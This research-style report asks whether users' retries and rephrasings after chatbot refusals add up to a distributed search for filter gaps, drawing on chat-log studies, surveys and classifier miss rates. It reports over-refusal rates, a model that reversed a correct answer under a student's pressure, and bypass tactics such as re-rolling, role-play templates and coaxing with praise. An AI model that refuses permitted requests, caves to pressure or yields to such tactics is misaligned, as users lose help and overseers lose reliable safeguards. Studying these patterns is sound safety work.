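# User rephrasing after refusals as an unintentional search for filter gaps

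## Refusals, filters and what would count as a search for gaps

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write replies piece by piece using patterns learned from vast amounts of text. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request for safety reasons, because of company policy or because it lacks the ability. Many people who get a refusal ask for the same thing again (a retry), often in different words (a rephrasing). Most of them presumably just want their answer. The question is whether millions of these retries together behave like a search for wordings that the safety systems miss, even if hardly anyone is looking for them.

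### Where a request can stop

Developers train the model itself to decline certain requests. For dangerous biology, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes training on invented examples, real user traffic and blends of the two, covering a wide range of hazardous agents and laboratory work. A refusal from this training reads like any other reply because the same model writes it.

Guard models are classifiers, separate from the main model, that label a message or a reply as allowed or not allowed. Google's *Process blocked responses*, a help page for developers who use its Gemini models, distinguishes between blocking a prompt before the model receives it and blocking the model's response. In two of the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, classifiers monitor the numbers that pass through the model as it writes. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text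 before it reaches the user while a separate check decides whether to stop it for good. Another system scans all conversations. A fast classifier picks out anything about biology or computer security, and a slower reasoning model compares that material with a list of threats and blocks the worst of it. Below, "filter" means any of these layers, as well as the model's own training.

Not every product has all of them. Google's *Safety settings* describes filters that developers can adjust by category and that are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. So the same question can be checked by a filter in one app but not in another that runs on the same model.

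The split between classifier blocks and model refusals also varies by model. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public refusal tests to six models and recorded which layer stopped each one. With Anthropic's Opus 5, a classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model itself refused another 790, so "the model refused" would have been wrong for about half of the stopped prompts. Of the classifier's blocks, 517 were on prompts the test makers had labelled harmless. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had only 146 blocks of this kind, and two smaller models had none. These tests are designed to provoke refusals, so the counts are weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

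Users can hardly tell whether the model or a safety filter stopped their request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. In 77% of cases, the model wrote a full refusal. Of those refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. In another 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and returned only an error. Someone who rewords after such a reply is mostly guessing at what went wrong.

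### Why wording matters

Developers can't list every sentence that a chatbot should decline to answer, so they train the model and its filters on examples until both handle those examples correctly. The trained system must also handle phrasings that nobody thought of, and it can make two kinds of error. A gap is a wording for which the system answers a request that its policy prohibits. A mistaken refusal, which researchers also call over-refusal, is a refusal of a request that the policy allows.

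The grading instructions in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) count even a partial refusal as mistaken if the request has a clear legitimate reading and the reply withholds help with it. Mistaken refusals can also happen on topics that don't look dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement about the safeguards for its next model, warned users that checks against computer crime might stop work with no obvious connection to computer security.

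Mistaken refusals are also the safest cases for studying how the refusal boundary works, because the requests are harmless. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked for recommendations of doctors, nursing homes and other local services in several paraphrases. The overall refusal rate was 31% for doctors and 40% for nursing homes, and almost all of the variation came from the phrasing, even though the underlying need was the same. Requests for a list were never refused, while requests for advice, or for someone to trust, were refused 64–84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes.

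Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, looked for this pattern systematically. They took 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal tests, generated five paraphrases of each, and kept those that stayed close in meaning and passed a safety check. They call it a contradiction when a model accepts one prompt and rejects another whose measured similarity to the first exceeds a set threshold. They found contradictions in several model families, with randomness in the models' replies turned off, so chance cannot explain the difference. Mistral 7B, a small model, refused 9.8% of close paraphrases with alarming vocabulary and 4.6% of prompts in the bulk of the collection. The models were mostly old or small, the researchers used a crude keyword search to spot refusals, and their similarity test was loose enough to let some real changes of meaning through.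 But *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found a similar sensitivity in older open models given the routine task of labelling whether a text is offensive. Llama 3 8B refused 55% of the time under the least restrictive version of the instructions, and the models tended to refuse less under the stricter ones.

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6's monitor show how often it lets through content it should block. On deliberately difficult cases, the monitor caught 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in computer security. In computer security, the check on prompts missed 25.1% of cases and the check on replies missed 20.2%. If the two failed independently, and if a catch by either one counts (as the overall figures suggest), only about 5% of cases would escape both, but 19.4% did. Evidently, cases that get past one check tend to get past the other. The model's own refusals might still stop some of these. In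 biology, OpenAI trains those refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the layers, so that they do not all miss the same cases.

Rewording a request can change what the user is asking for. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. Of these, 263 were no longer refused. If the policy allows explanations, as many policies do, a user who settles for one has not found a gap. In this report, a rephrasing therefore has to keep the original aim.

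### Why chance matters

A model generates its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

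The opening words of a reply often determine whether it becomes a refusal. Suppose that at a temperature of one, a reply has an 88% chance of opening as a refusal and a 12% chance of opening as an answer. About one in eight identical requests would then get an answer. At half that temperature, fewer than one in fifty would. A user who sends exactly the same words again (a re-roll) gets another random draw at the same odds, whether or not they know it.

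Resending a refused prompt unchanged sometimes gets an answer by luck. Jordan took the prompts that a model had refused in writing, excluding the openly harmful set, and sent each one four more times in new conversations. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15% of them drew a mixture of refusals and answers. A looser rule for borderline replies pushed every model's share above 20%, so the figures can be trusted for little more than their order of magnitude. The share could well be lower for requests that a policy is firmly intended to block.

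Chance matters less for a guard on the input, since a classifier normally returns the same result for the same text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, another page for developers, says that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal. But a guard on the output checks a new text each time the model responds, so a gap can be a random draw in which a request that usually fails succeeds, rather than a particular wording.

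### The claim, and what would have to be true

tianpan.co's *The Bypass Vocabulary*, a post that Tian Pan published in May 2026 for teams who build products on language models, puts the claim at full strength. On Pan's account ordinary users meet a refusal, add a few polite words of context, get their answer and tell their friends. The wording spreads on social media, and within weeks a noticeable share of the traffic that the filters used to stop is going through. Pan even describes the trace this would leave in a company's logs: a borderline request, a refusal, an edited request and a success, all in one session. The post offers no data, so it is a hypothesis. Pan also uses "jailbreak" for all of this behaviour. Here the word means a deliberate attempt to make a model produce what it should refuse, and many of the users in Pan's story would not qualify.

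For the crowd's retries to amount to a distributed search, three conditions would have to hold, and any of them could fail.

- **Variation:** people try different wordings. If nearly everyone gives up, or makes the same obvious change, a million users explore little more than a handful would.
- **Selection:** refusals prompt the changes, and a success ends the attempt. The last wording in a chain of retries is then more likely than the earlier ones to be one that works.
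- **Retention:** a wording that worked reaches other people, who use it again.

Retention distinguishes a search from many lucky guesses. If every user starts from nothing, some fraction of the requests that a policy means to block will get through. That fraction may be uncomfortably large, but users as a group don't get better at bypassing the filter. If successful wordings spread, the fraction can rise. Chat logs can show variation and selection within a conversation, but evidence of retention has to come from elsewhere, because users share wordings in forums, videos and private messages.

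Defenders can also retain what users try. OpenAI includes real user traffic in its safety training, and Pan wants companies to build their tests from successful retries. Companies may fix a gap sooner when thousands of people find it by accident than when a single careful attacker keeps it secret.

### Intent and effect

None of the three conditions refers to anyone's intentions. For example, a public library's chatbot might have a single rule, that it may discuss the ending of a detective novel only with people who have finished the book. Four readers ask it who the murderer is, in the same words, and it refuses all four.

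Ana shrugs and closes the window. Ben truthfully explains that he finished the book last week and is leading a reading group on it tonight, and he gets an answer. Clara, who is halfway through the book, takes the refusal for a glitch and sends the same question again. The chatbot's responses vary randomly, and this time it names the murderer. David is also halfway through, but he knows the rule and sets out to trick the system, and we can suppose that he succeeds.

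Ana has revealed nothing. Ben has corrected a mistaken refusal, which was understandable because the chatbot lacked the fact that made his request acceptable. Clara and David have each found a gap, Clara in a random draw and David in a wording. Only David attempted a jailbreak, and despite his bad intent he would have found nothing if the trick had failed. Clara had no bad intent when she found her gap. Chat logs would be needed to learn how often real users behave like each of the four.

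Ben's case is awkward because his message corrects a mistake only if it is true. If he posts it online and readers who have not finished the book copy it, the same words open a gap. A filter that sees only that message cannot check whether it is true, though a guard that reads the earlier conversation has slightly more to go on. Pan concedes much of this on tianpan.co, where he writes that the framings that get past filters are real use cases for somebody. But this makes one of his proposed measurements, the rate at which retries succeed after a refusal, less useful, because that rate rises both when a gap spreads and when more people like Ben explain themselves.

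Providers have to make rules for all four readers at once. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic charges developers for certain refusals even when the model produced no output, to disrupt attempts to get around the safeguards "at scale". The charge applies in three categories where Anthropic measures few false positives, which do not include computer security. In effect, retries cost more where the person retrying is least likely to be a harmless user like Ben. Yet one of the three categories covers requests for the model's internal reasoning, where Anthropic tells developers to reword the prompt and to contact support if that fails. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter safeguards for GPT-5.6 would get in the way of harmless users, and let them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

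Who is asking matters less in tests of robustness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as a prompt designed to get around refusal training, but one of its tests gives an attacker *n* attempts and counts a single unsafe answer as a failure. By that standard, it doesn't matter whether the attempts come from one determined person or from *n* strangers. However, the attackers in OpenAI's test adapt to each answer, and strangers can match that only if they change their wording after a refusal and learn from one another.

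## What users do after a refusal: evidence from chat logs

Chat logs can show whether people change their wording after a refusal. Researchers outside the AI companies mostly rely on two public collections. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where anyone could try 25 models without registering, collected between April and August 2023. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models, whose users agreed that researchers could publish their conversations. Its largest version has about 4.7 million conversations from 2023 to 2025.

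Refusals are rare in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sampled several thousand replies and found that about 2.5% of those in the first collection and fewer than 1% of those in the second were refusals. Because the collections are so large, this rarity is less of a problem than the possibility that people who ask for things that models refuse may differ from other users. If they tend to leave early, that may have more to do with what they wanted than with the refusal.

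### The same prompt, refused and answered

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chance to get around this. Because a model samples its replies, it sometimes refuses a prompt that it answers at other times. Chance decides which of the users who sent that prompt get a refusal, so a difference in what they do next is probably an effect of the refusal. Researchers call this a natural experiment because it works like an experiment, though nobody set it up as one. The procedure has four steps.

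1. A language model labels the first reply in each conversation as a refusal or not.
2. Kireyev records whether the user then sent another message in the same conversation. Any message counts, even an empty one.
3. Software turns the user's opening message into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and adds a risk score from OpenAI's moderation classifier. Only messages that score above 0.01 stay in the analysis. The cutoff is low, but it removes the plainly harmless requests, which models hardly ever refuse.
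4. Kireyev compares refused conversations with answered ones whose opening messages were nearly the same.

The quantity to estimate is τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1], the average effect of a refusal on whether the user continues, among conversations where the model refused (T = 1). Y(1) is 1 if the user would continue after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for a user who gets an answer. Nobody can observe Y(0) for a refused user, so a statistical model has to predict it from the opening message.

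In one of Kireyev's examples, a request for a fan-fiction episode based on the film *Encanto* appears word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once. The statistical model predicted that one of the refused users would have had a 29% chance of continuing after an answer. That user left, which adds to the estimated loss from refusing. The user who got the answer also left, despite a predicted 37% chance of continuing. This suggests the predictions were too optimistic for this kind of request, so the method uses the answered conversation to reduce the estimated loss. Across all 36,410 conversations with this version, the estimated loss from refusing was 13.4 percentage points in the share of users who continued.

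Kireyev analysed 354,127 conversations with 15 models, drawn from LMSYS-Chat-1M, ordinary WildChat traffic and a WildChat sample that Kireyev selected for risky content. Each pairing of a model with one of these pools is a "cell", and 13 of the 19 cells had enough data for a precise estimate. The method works least well on the strictest models. Llama 2 13B, for example, refused 68% of its risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that there was little chance variation in which prompts it refused.

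In seven of the 13 precise cells, a refusal significantly lowered the share of users who continued. The drop ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-4o in the risky sample to 17.4 points for the original GPT-4. The other six cells showed no clear effect.

In the raw data, users of Koala 13B, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. Comparing near-identical prompts reduced that gap to about 3 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero, so most of the raw gap came from the kind of request. When Kireyev had a different classifier label the refusals, six of the seven effects remained significant, though that check treated every conversation as if it came from a different person. A hidden factor, such as a phrase that marks a jailbreak but that the embedding misses, could still distort the results. In six of the 13 cells, such a factor would have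 to at least triple the odds of a refusal between matched prompts to overturn the finding.

The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. For the same version of GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in ordinary WildChat traffic and 2.9 points in the risky sample, so much of the effect depends on who is asking.

### What people send next

Most users sent nothing more after a refusal. Of the 22,242 refused conversations in Kireyev's 13 cells, the user wrote again in 3,046, or about one in seven. Many of the others would have left after an answer too. Still, Ana, who closed the window when the library's chatbot refused her, seems typical, at least judging by single conversations.

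A language model sorted all 3,046 of these messages by type, along with 2,000 messages that users sent after an answer. The percentages below leave out empty messages.

| Type of message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retries or rephrases the request (after an answer: "repeats or refines" it) | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Uses jailbreak-style tactics or escalates | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
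| Complains without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, goodbyes and small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

After an answer, 83% of messages also went back to the earlier request, so the 58% after refusals does not prove that refusals set off rewording. The two figures do not measure quite the same behaviour, because Kireyev had to word that category differently for answered conversations, where people naturally ask for a change or an addition. Still, people who stayed in a conversation mostly stayed on the subject, whether the model had just refused or answered.

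The difference after a refusal is clearer in how people continue. Jailbreak-style tactics, such as role-play set-ups, manipulation and threats, were three times as common after a refusal as after an answer, and complaints were eight times as common. The categories were based on what a message looked like, so a person who pasted in a template without much thought would be in the same category as someone who had planned an attack.

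The 58% figure is limited as evidence of a distributed search because it combines users who sent the same words again with users who changed them, and only the second group adds variation. The table also doesn't record what changed, so a user who adds a reason for asking and a user who cuts the request to three words both count as rephrasing.

Refusals led to a visible retry in about 2,460 of the 22,242 refused conversations, or one in nine, counting retries, jailbreak-style messages and empty messages together. At that rate, a service with millions of refusals would still see a great many attempts. The true share is probably higher, because the count excludes people who tried again somewhere else.

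### Retries without new words

The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo in the risky WildChat sample, where users were an estimated 8.2 points *more* likely to continue after a refusal. The estimate is very uncertain after adjusting for repeat users (95% interval −5.9 to 22.2), so it's weak evidence that refusals made anyone stay.

After a refusal, 41% of their messages were empty. The chatbot treated an empty message as a new turn and wrote another reply, so sending one had much the same effect as regenerating the response. Kireyev spot-checked these conversations and found that the model often produced the content it had just refused, but gives no rate. Only 1.3% of messages after an answer in the same cell were empty, so the users were not just in the habit of sending blanks. In every other cell, the share after a refusal was 5.5% or less, so at least two-thirds of all empty messages after refusals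 came from this one cell.

Kireyev links this to the length of the refusals. Half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in this cell were no longer than 62 characters, and the positive estimate came entirely from the shorter half. Users can re-roll a brief stock refusal with almost no effort. Some who did so may have worked out that it helped. Others may have been impatient, or pressed Enter to see whether the chatbot was stuck, much as Clara took her refusal for a glitch.

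The extra persistence also seems to come from particular individuals who kept trying after refusals, rather than from GPT-3.5 Turbo's users in general. When Kireyev matched pairs of near-identical prompts in this cell, the estimate was 7.0 points. When the two prompts in each pair had to come from different network addresses, it fell to 1.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This comparison is possible only because the same people were refused in one conversation and answered in another. In the three largest cells of the risky sample, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs shared a network address. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo cell, 455 of the 739 pairs were almost word-for-word identical. One user sent a well-known role-play template, attributed in the message to GitHub, in two conversations in the same month. The user left the conversation where the model refused it and continued the one where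 it didn't.

This looks a lot like people retrying in new conversations. There are some reasons for caution:

- A network address is not a person. A household or an office can share one.
- Someone may have got an answer first and sent the prompt again later to get another version. Kireyev gives the month of the matched examples but not which conversation came first.
- Matching looks for the most similar prompts, and the prompts most similar to yours are likely to be your own. So the 77–84% is not the share of refusals that people retry.

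The *Encanto* request is ambiguous in the same way. Ten identical copies of such a specific idea suggest that one person kept sending it, but Kireyev does not say whether the copies came from one address or several.

If even some of these pairs are retries, people who leave a conversation have not always given up on their request. Kireyev says the study measures whether people continue a conversation, not whether they leave the service. The method also assumes that conversations do not affect each other, and a retry in a new window breaks that assumption. Some of the drop of up to 17.4 points could therefore come from people who opened a new chat and tried again. Companies that follow Tian Pan's advice to look for a single-session trace would miss these retries.

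The risky conversations also come from fewer people than their number suggests. In the GPT-4 Turbo cell that contains the *Encanto* request, 93% of conversations came from an address with more than one conversation in the cell, and there were about eight conversations per address. Across WildChat, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of users had only one conversation. A search by a few thousand persistent people is still distributed, but their attempts are less varied than the same number of attempts would be if each came from a different person, especially if many are copies of one prompt.

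### Rewording as ordinary repair

People often reword requests to chatbots for reasons unrelated to safety. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that repeating or rephrasing the request was among the most frequent kinds of feedback in 300 manually annotated conversations. Liu and colleagues found that refusals did not explain the negative feedback in the logs, a category that includes rephrasing. Refusals were about as common before negative feedback as before other messages, so people were mostly reacting to poor answers.

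Liu and colleagues found one sign of a process closer to selection. Users tended to praise a model when it complied with an inappropriate request, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M some used praise to coax it into harmful tasks. Training a model on positive feedback without checking what users were praising could therefore reinforce gaps in its filter.

The most recent evidence comes from *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which covers 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, a consumer product, from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with a tool that protects privacy, so the researchers saw only summaries of groups of conversations. About half of the conversations had some friction, meaning anything that slowed a user down, such as a vague request, a wrong answer or a misunderstanding.

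Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, most often by correcting the model or supplying something that was missing (49.7%). In another 22.3% they repeated or restated the request. Restating was one of the less successful methods. Conversations in which users only changed the language of a request were unproductive 19.8% of the time, while 81.5% of those in which they challenged the model's reasoning were productive. These outcomes follow friction of every kind, so they are weak evidence of how likely users are to get past a refusal.

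Adversarial intent accounted for only 0.6% of the friction. This figure may understate it, because Anthropic had already removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, which were fewer than 5% of the total but presumably included many of the adversarial ones. Even in the remaining conversations, the analysis found a group of users who pushed past refusals with claims of urgency, emotional appeals or appeals to authority. Restarts made up 0.8% of responses to friction, but that counts only people who started over within the same chat. It misses anyone who opened a new one, as Kireyev's matched pairs suggest many do.

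In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this blind spot by collecting full chat histories. They analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates, who donated their ChatGPT histories from December 2022 to January 2024. One student gave ChatGPT a job-interview question to answer, and it declined because it had no personal qualifications or experience. The student then asked how *they* could answer the question, got a useful outline, and asked for a sample answer, which ChatGPT provided. The request was harmless, so the rewording corrected a mistaken refusal and did not expose a gap in the filter. Another student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book. It replied that it could not see images, and the student typed a one-word insult and left.

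Repeated rewording seems to wear people out. Students tended to use ChatGPT less after weeks in which they revised more prompts, and also after weeks in which it stated its limits more often. The exact figures are fragile because the model included 42 types of message and only 36 students, but this fatigue helps to explain why so many of Kireyev's conversations simply end.

Ordinary repair can also turn into pressure. In one very long session, a student kept insisting on a wrong answer to a statistics question until ChatGPT had reversed itself three times and accepted it. Much later in the session, the student tried this again on another question, and this time ChatGPT did not change its answer. These questions did not involve safety, but the student had learned from a success and reused the method, which is a small-scale form of retention by a single user.

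Learning of this sort may be uncommon. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that their habits barely changed. The complexity of a typical user's messages rose by 6–10%, and the share of completed tasks by at most 2%. The user population changed about three times as much, because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. These measures are coarse, and someone could pick up a single useful phrase without affecting them. Still, the results suggest that any improvement in wording over time comes less from individual practice than from newcomers or from what people tell each other.

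People also reworded failed requests to earlier chatbots. *Analyzing and Simulating User Utterance Reformulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Wang and Balog, 2022) analysed the conversations of 150 crowd workers with five bots that recommended films, music or travel. These bots often failed to understand a request, and 62% of the rewordings came right after such a failure. Persistent users typically rephrased the request, then simplified it and finally gave up. The pattern was much the same whether or not they had asked a bot for recommendations before. The researchers had told everyone to keep trying different wordings until they got a good recommendation, so the study is better evidence of how people reword requests than of how often they choose to.

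Simplifying a request makes sense when a bot has misunderstood it. Pan describes nearly the opposite, with people adding polite context until the request passes the filter. If many users respond to a safety refusal as they would to a misunderstanding, by saying the same thing in fewer words, they try rather different wordings from those an attacker would. Kireyev's categories do not separate safety refusals from misunderstandings.

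### What the logs leave out

Researchers can rarely tell from logs what a user intended, or whether an explanation like Ben's is true. They have to ask people about their motives, and self-reports may be unreliable.

The success rate of rewording is also missing, and that matters more here. Kireyev studies only the first message after a refusal, because later turns depend on everything that has happened in between, and looks further only in a spot check of empty messages. Zheng and colleagues counted what they call jailbreak attempts and successes in LMSYS-Chat-1M. For GPT-4, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged a user's message in 368 conversations, and in 109 of these it also flagged a reply. But their definition of a jailbreak requires neither a refusal nor any intention to get around one, and the flagged text can include sexual fiction that a user asked for once and received. The ratio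 of 109 to 368 therefore doesn't measure how often a second wording works.

The evidence supports only half of the case for selection. Refusals clearly change what some people send, but it is still an assumption, though a natural one, that people stop once they succeed.

The users are also unusual. Ai2, the institute behind WildChat, warns that its chatbot mostly attracted developers and others connected to the IT sector, and that anonymity may have encouraged toxic conversations. The service was free, needed no account and lacked the usual limits on use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests it may therefore have drawn people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. But users knew their conversations would be shared, which may have made some of them more careful. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resembled the most active Copilot users much more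 than typical ones.

LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different bias. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes its conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models, and adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. Someone testing a model's limits may be looking for a refusal. In that case they have no reason to try again after getting one, and their leaving isn't evidence that they were disappointed.

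Some of the "users" are automated. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that over 200,000 WildChat transcripts probably came from a single automated agent. Hicke and Tomlinson found so many templated, script-like prompts in the later data that they excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis. Kireyev's conversations with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini come largely from that later period. A script that sends one prompt and moves on behaves the same whether or not the model refused, so scripts would pull the measured effect towards zero. This may partly explain why three of the six cells without a clear effect are from these two models.

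*A paradox of AI fluency* also found 4,335 variations of a single prompt for the image generator Midjourney in a dataset of about 27,000 conversations. The prompt had gone viral in 2023 but apparently didn't work very well. Long, distinctive wordings that users copy are evidently easy to find in logs, but their popularity is poor evidence that they work.

The models in Kireyev's study are also old. The newest dates from April 2025 and most are from 2023 or 2024, and Kireyev warns against applying the study's effect sizes to consumer products. The Claude.ai study is current, but it excludes the conversations that matter most for studying filter gaps. A company could do much better with its own logs, because the analysis costs about 30 cents per thousand conversations by Kireyev's estimate, and the company can link a person's conversations through their account. Outside researchers have only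 a scrambled network address.

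## What users say they do and why: surveys and preference studies

The most direct evidence on why people retry comes from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), a survey conducted in the UK in June and July 2024. The researchers screened 3,270 adults, a sample that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and found that 1,166 used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. Some of these did not complete the main survey, and the researchers excluded others who rushed, failed an attention check or turned out not to use chatbots, leaving 906 regular users.

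### How many people have tried

Grosse and Ebert asked people whether a chatbot had ever "intentionally refused an answer or a task". Of the 834 people whose answers they report, 57.9% said never, 22.3% said once and 19.8% said several times. Grosse and Ebert then asked those who had met a refusal whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce something it had refused at first. Of those who answered, 231 said yes and 107 said no. About half of those who said yes had tried more than once.

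Those 231 people are about 28% of the 834 and about 68% of the 338 who answered the second question. The 28% describes how common the behaviour is among regular users, and it depends heavily on how many of them ever meet a refusal. If half as many had met one and people had reacted the same way, the figure would have been about 14%. The 68% comes closer to measuring how people react, but it covers only those who remember a refusal, and they may ask for riskier things than other users.

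Both figures measure the share of people who have challenged at least one refusal, not the share of refusals challenged. Someone who met twenty refusals and challenged one counts as a yes. This partly explains why 68% is so much higher than the one in nine refused conversations that include a retry in Kireyev's chat logs. At a rate of one in nine, a person would need about ten refusals to have a 68% chance of having retried at least once.

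That can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the people who had been refused reported only one refusal. Even if all 165 people with several refusals had tried to get around one, at least 66 of the 186 people with a single refusal must have tried too. That is 35%, about three times the rate in the logs.

There are a few possible reasons for the gap. People probably remember the refusals they argued with better than the ones they accepted. They may also have retried in a new chat, which Kireyev could not count. And there was no answer option between "Yes, once" and "Yes, frequently", so none fit someone with two or three refusals.

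The survey has no data on what people did when they tried, or whether it worked. Someone who answered yes could have carefully reworded the request, repeated it in the same words or copied a role-play template from a website. So the survey supports the idea that many people push back, but it can't show how varied their attempts were.

It also gives little reason to think that only a specialist group does this. Men and people who rated themselves as good with chatbots were overrepresented among the 231. But when Grosse and Ebert put these traits into a regression with age, education and other variables, none of them reliably predicted who had tried.

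### Why they try

Grosse and Ebert offered three reasons, plus a space for others, and people could pick more than one. Exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries got 129 mentions, fun or entertainment 121, and getting the desired information 120. With 231 people answering, each reason applied to slightly more than half of them. 65 people gave two of the reasons and 38 gave all three, which leaves about 126 with just one. (The paper prints 191 for this last group, but that does not fit its other totals.)

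The even split matters because the argument about selection assumes that people stop once they succeed. That assumption is reasonable for someone who wants a piece of information, but a person exploring the boundaries has less reason to stop, since a success can encourage them to see what else works. They may also try a wider range of wordings than people who just want an answer, though respondents were not asked about this.

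The reason "to obtain desired information" also covers very different people. Ben, who had finished the detective novel, would tick it, and so would someone who wanted instructions for a crime. Two participants wrote in other reasons, and both sound harmless. One was writing a book that needed a gory scene. The other tried again because "I knew that it had interpreted my input incorrectly". Clearing up a misunderstanding often helps. Of the Claude.ai conversations Shao and colleagues analysed in which users resolved an ambiguity, 67.1% ended productively, though few of these involved refusals.

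Studies of companion and role-play chatbots show more about what people want when a filter blocks them. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined Reddit posts by users of such bots and found far more complaints about too little sexual content than about too much. These users looked for a way around the filter so they could continue a story. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes a Character.AI user who probed what the moderation would allow while trying to get a violent scene that suited the character. Testing the boundaries is hard to separate from wanting the content here, which may be why so many people in the UK survey gave more than one reason.

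Grosse and Ebert call this "jailbreaking", which they define broadly as trying to overcome a system's built-in limitations, but they suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most cases better. By the definition used here, some of the 231 would not count as jailbreakers, because the chatbot had refused something that its policy allowed. They don't conclude that curiosity is harmless, however. If a company connects a chatbot to its customer or payroll records, an employee who gets past the filter for fun sees the same data as one who meant to steal it.

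### How far to trust the answers

The survey depends on people recognising a refusal and remembering it. When Grosse and Ebert tried out a draft on three volunteers, all three found the questions about refusals and jailbreaking unclear. They rewrote the questions, and the next four testers had only minor comments. Even so, people counted different things as refusals in the final survey. When asked how they had noticed the refusal, 199 people said that the chatbot showed its policy or terms of use, 159 that it kept failing to provide what they wanted, and 47 that it returned an error. Some of these were surely safety refusals, but others may have been faults or requests the chatbot couldn't fulfil.

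People may also hide behaviour that sounds like misconduct, although the survey was anonymous and mildly worded. Others may exaggerate it if getting around a chatbot's rules seems clever. Neither can be checked, because Grosse and Ebert chose not to collect anyone's conversations.

The answers are also more than two years old, and no newer survey seems to have asked the same questions. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, reports what people use chatbots for and how often, with about a quarter using them daily. People who regularly used chatbots in mid-2024 were relatively early adopters, so those who started later may be less inclined to experiment. They also use different models, which refuse requests differently. The 28% is therefore more likely to be out of date than the list of motives.

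### How people judge different refusals

A refusal can be a single curt sentence or a helpful paragraph about something else. If the style affects how people feel, it might also affect whether they try again. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested the first part of this with 480 people in the US. (This is a different team from the one behind LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose first author is also called Zheng.)

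Each participant put two questions to each of four chatbots. The questions sounded neutral, but each came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, a request for classic jokes was either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or for material to offend particular groups. For half of the participants, the chatbots answered the requests with innocent motives and refused those with malicious ones. For the other half, they did the reverse. The researchers had prepared all the replies in advance, in five styles:

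- **Direct refusal:** the chatbot declines and says nothing more.
- **Refusal with an explanation:** it declines and gives a reason.
- **Redirection:** it declines but offers related, safer information.
- **Partial compliance:** it gives general information without usable details, and never mentions that it is holding anything back.
- **Full compliance:** it answers the question.

Participants rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings that follow from the study's regression:

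| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

An explanation raised satisfaction by about 0.8 points over a direct refusal, and partial compliance raised it by 2 points. Explanations helped most with transparency, where they reversed more than half of the drop caused by a direct refusal.

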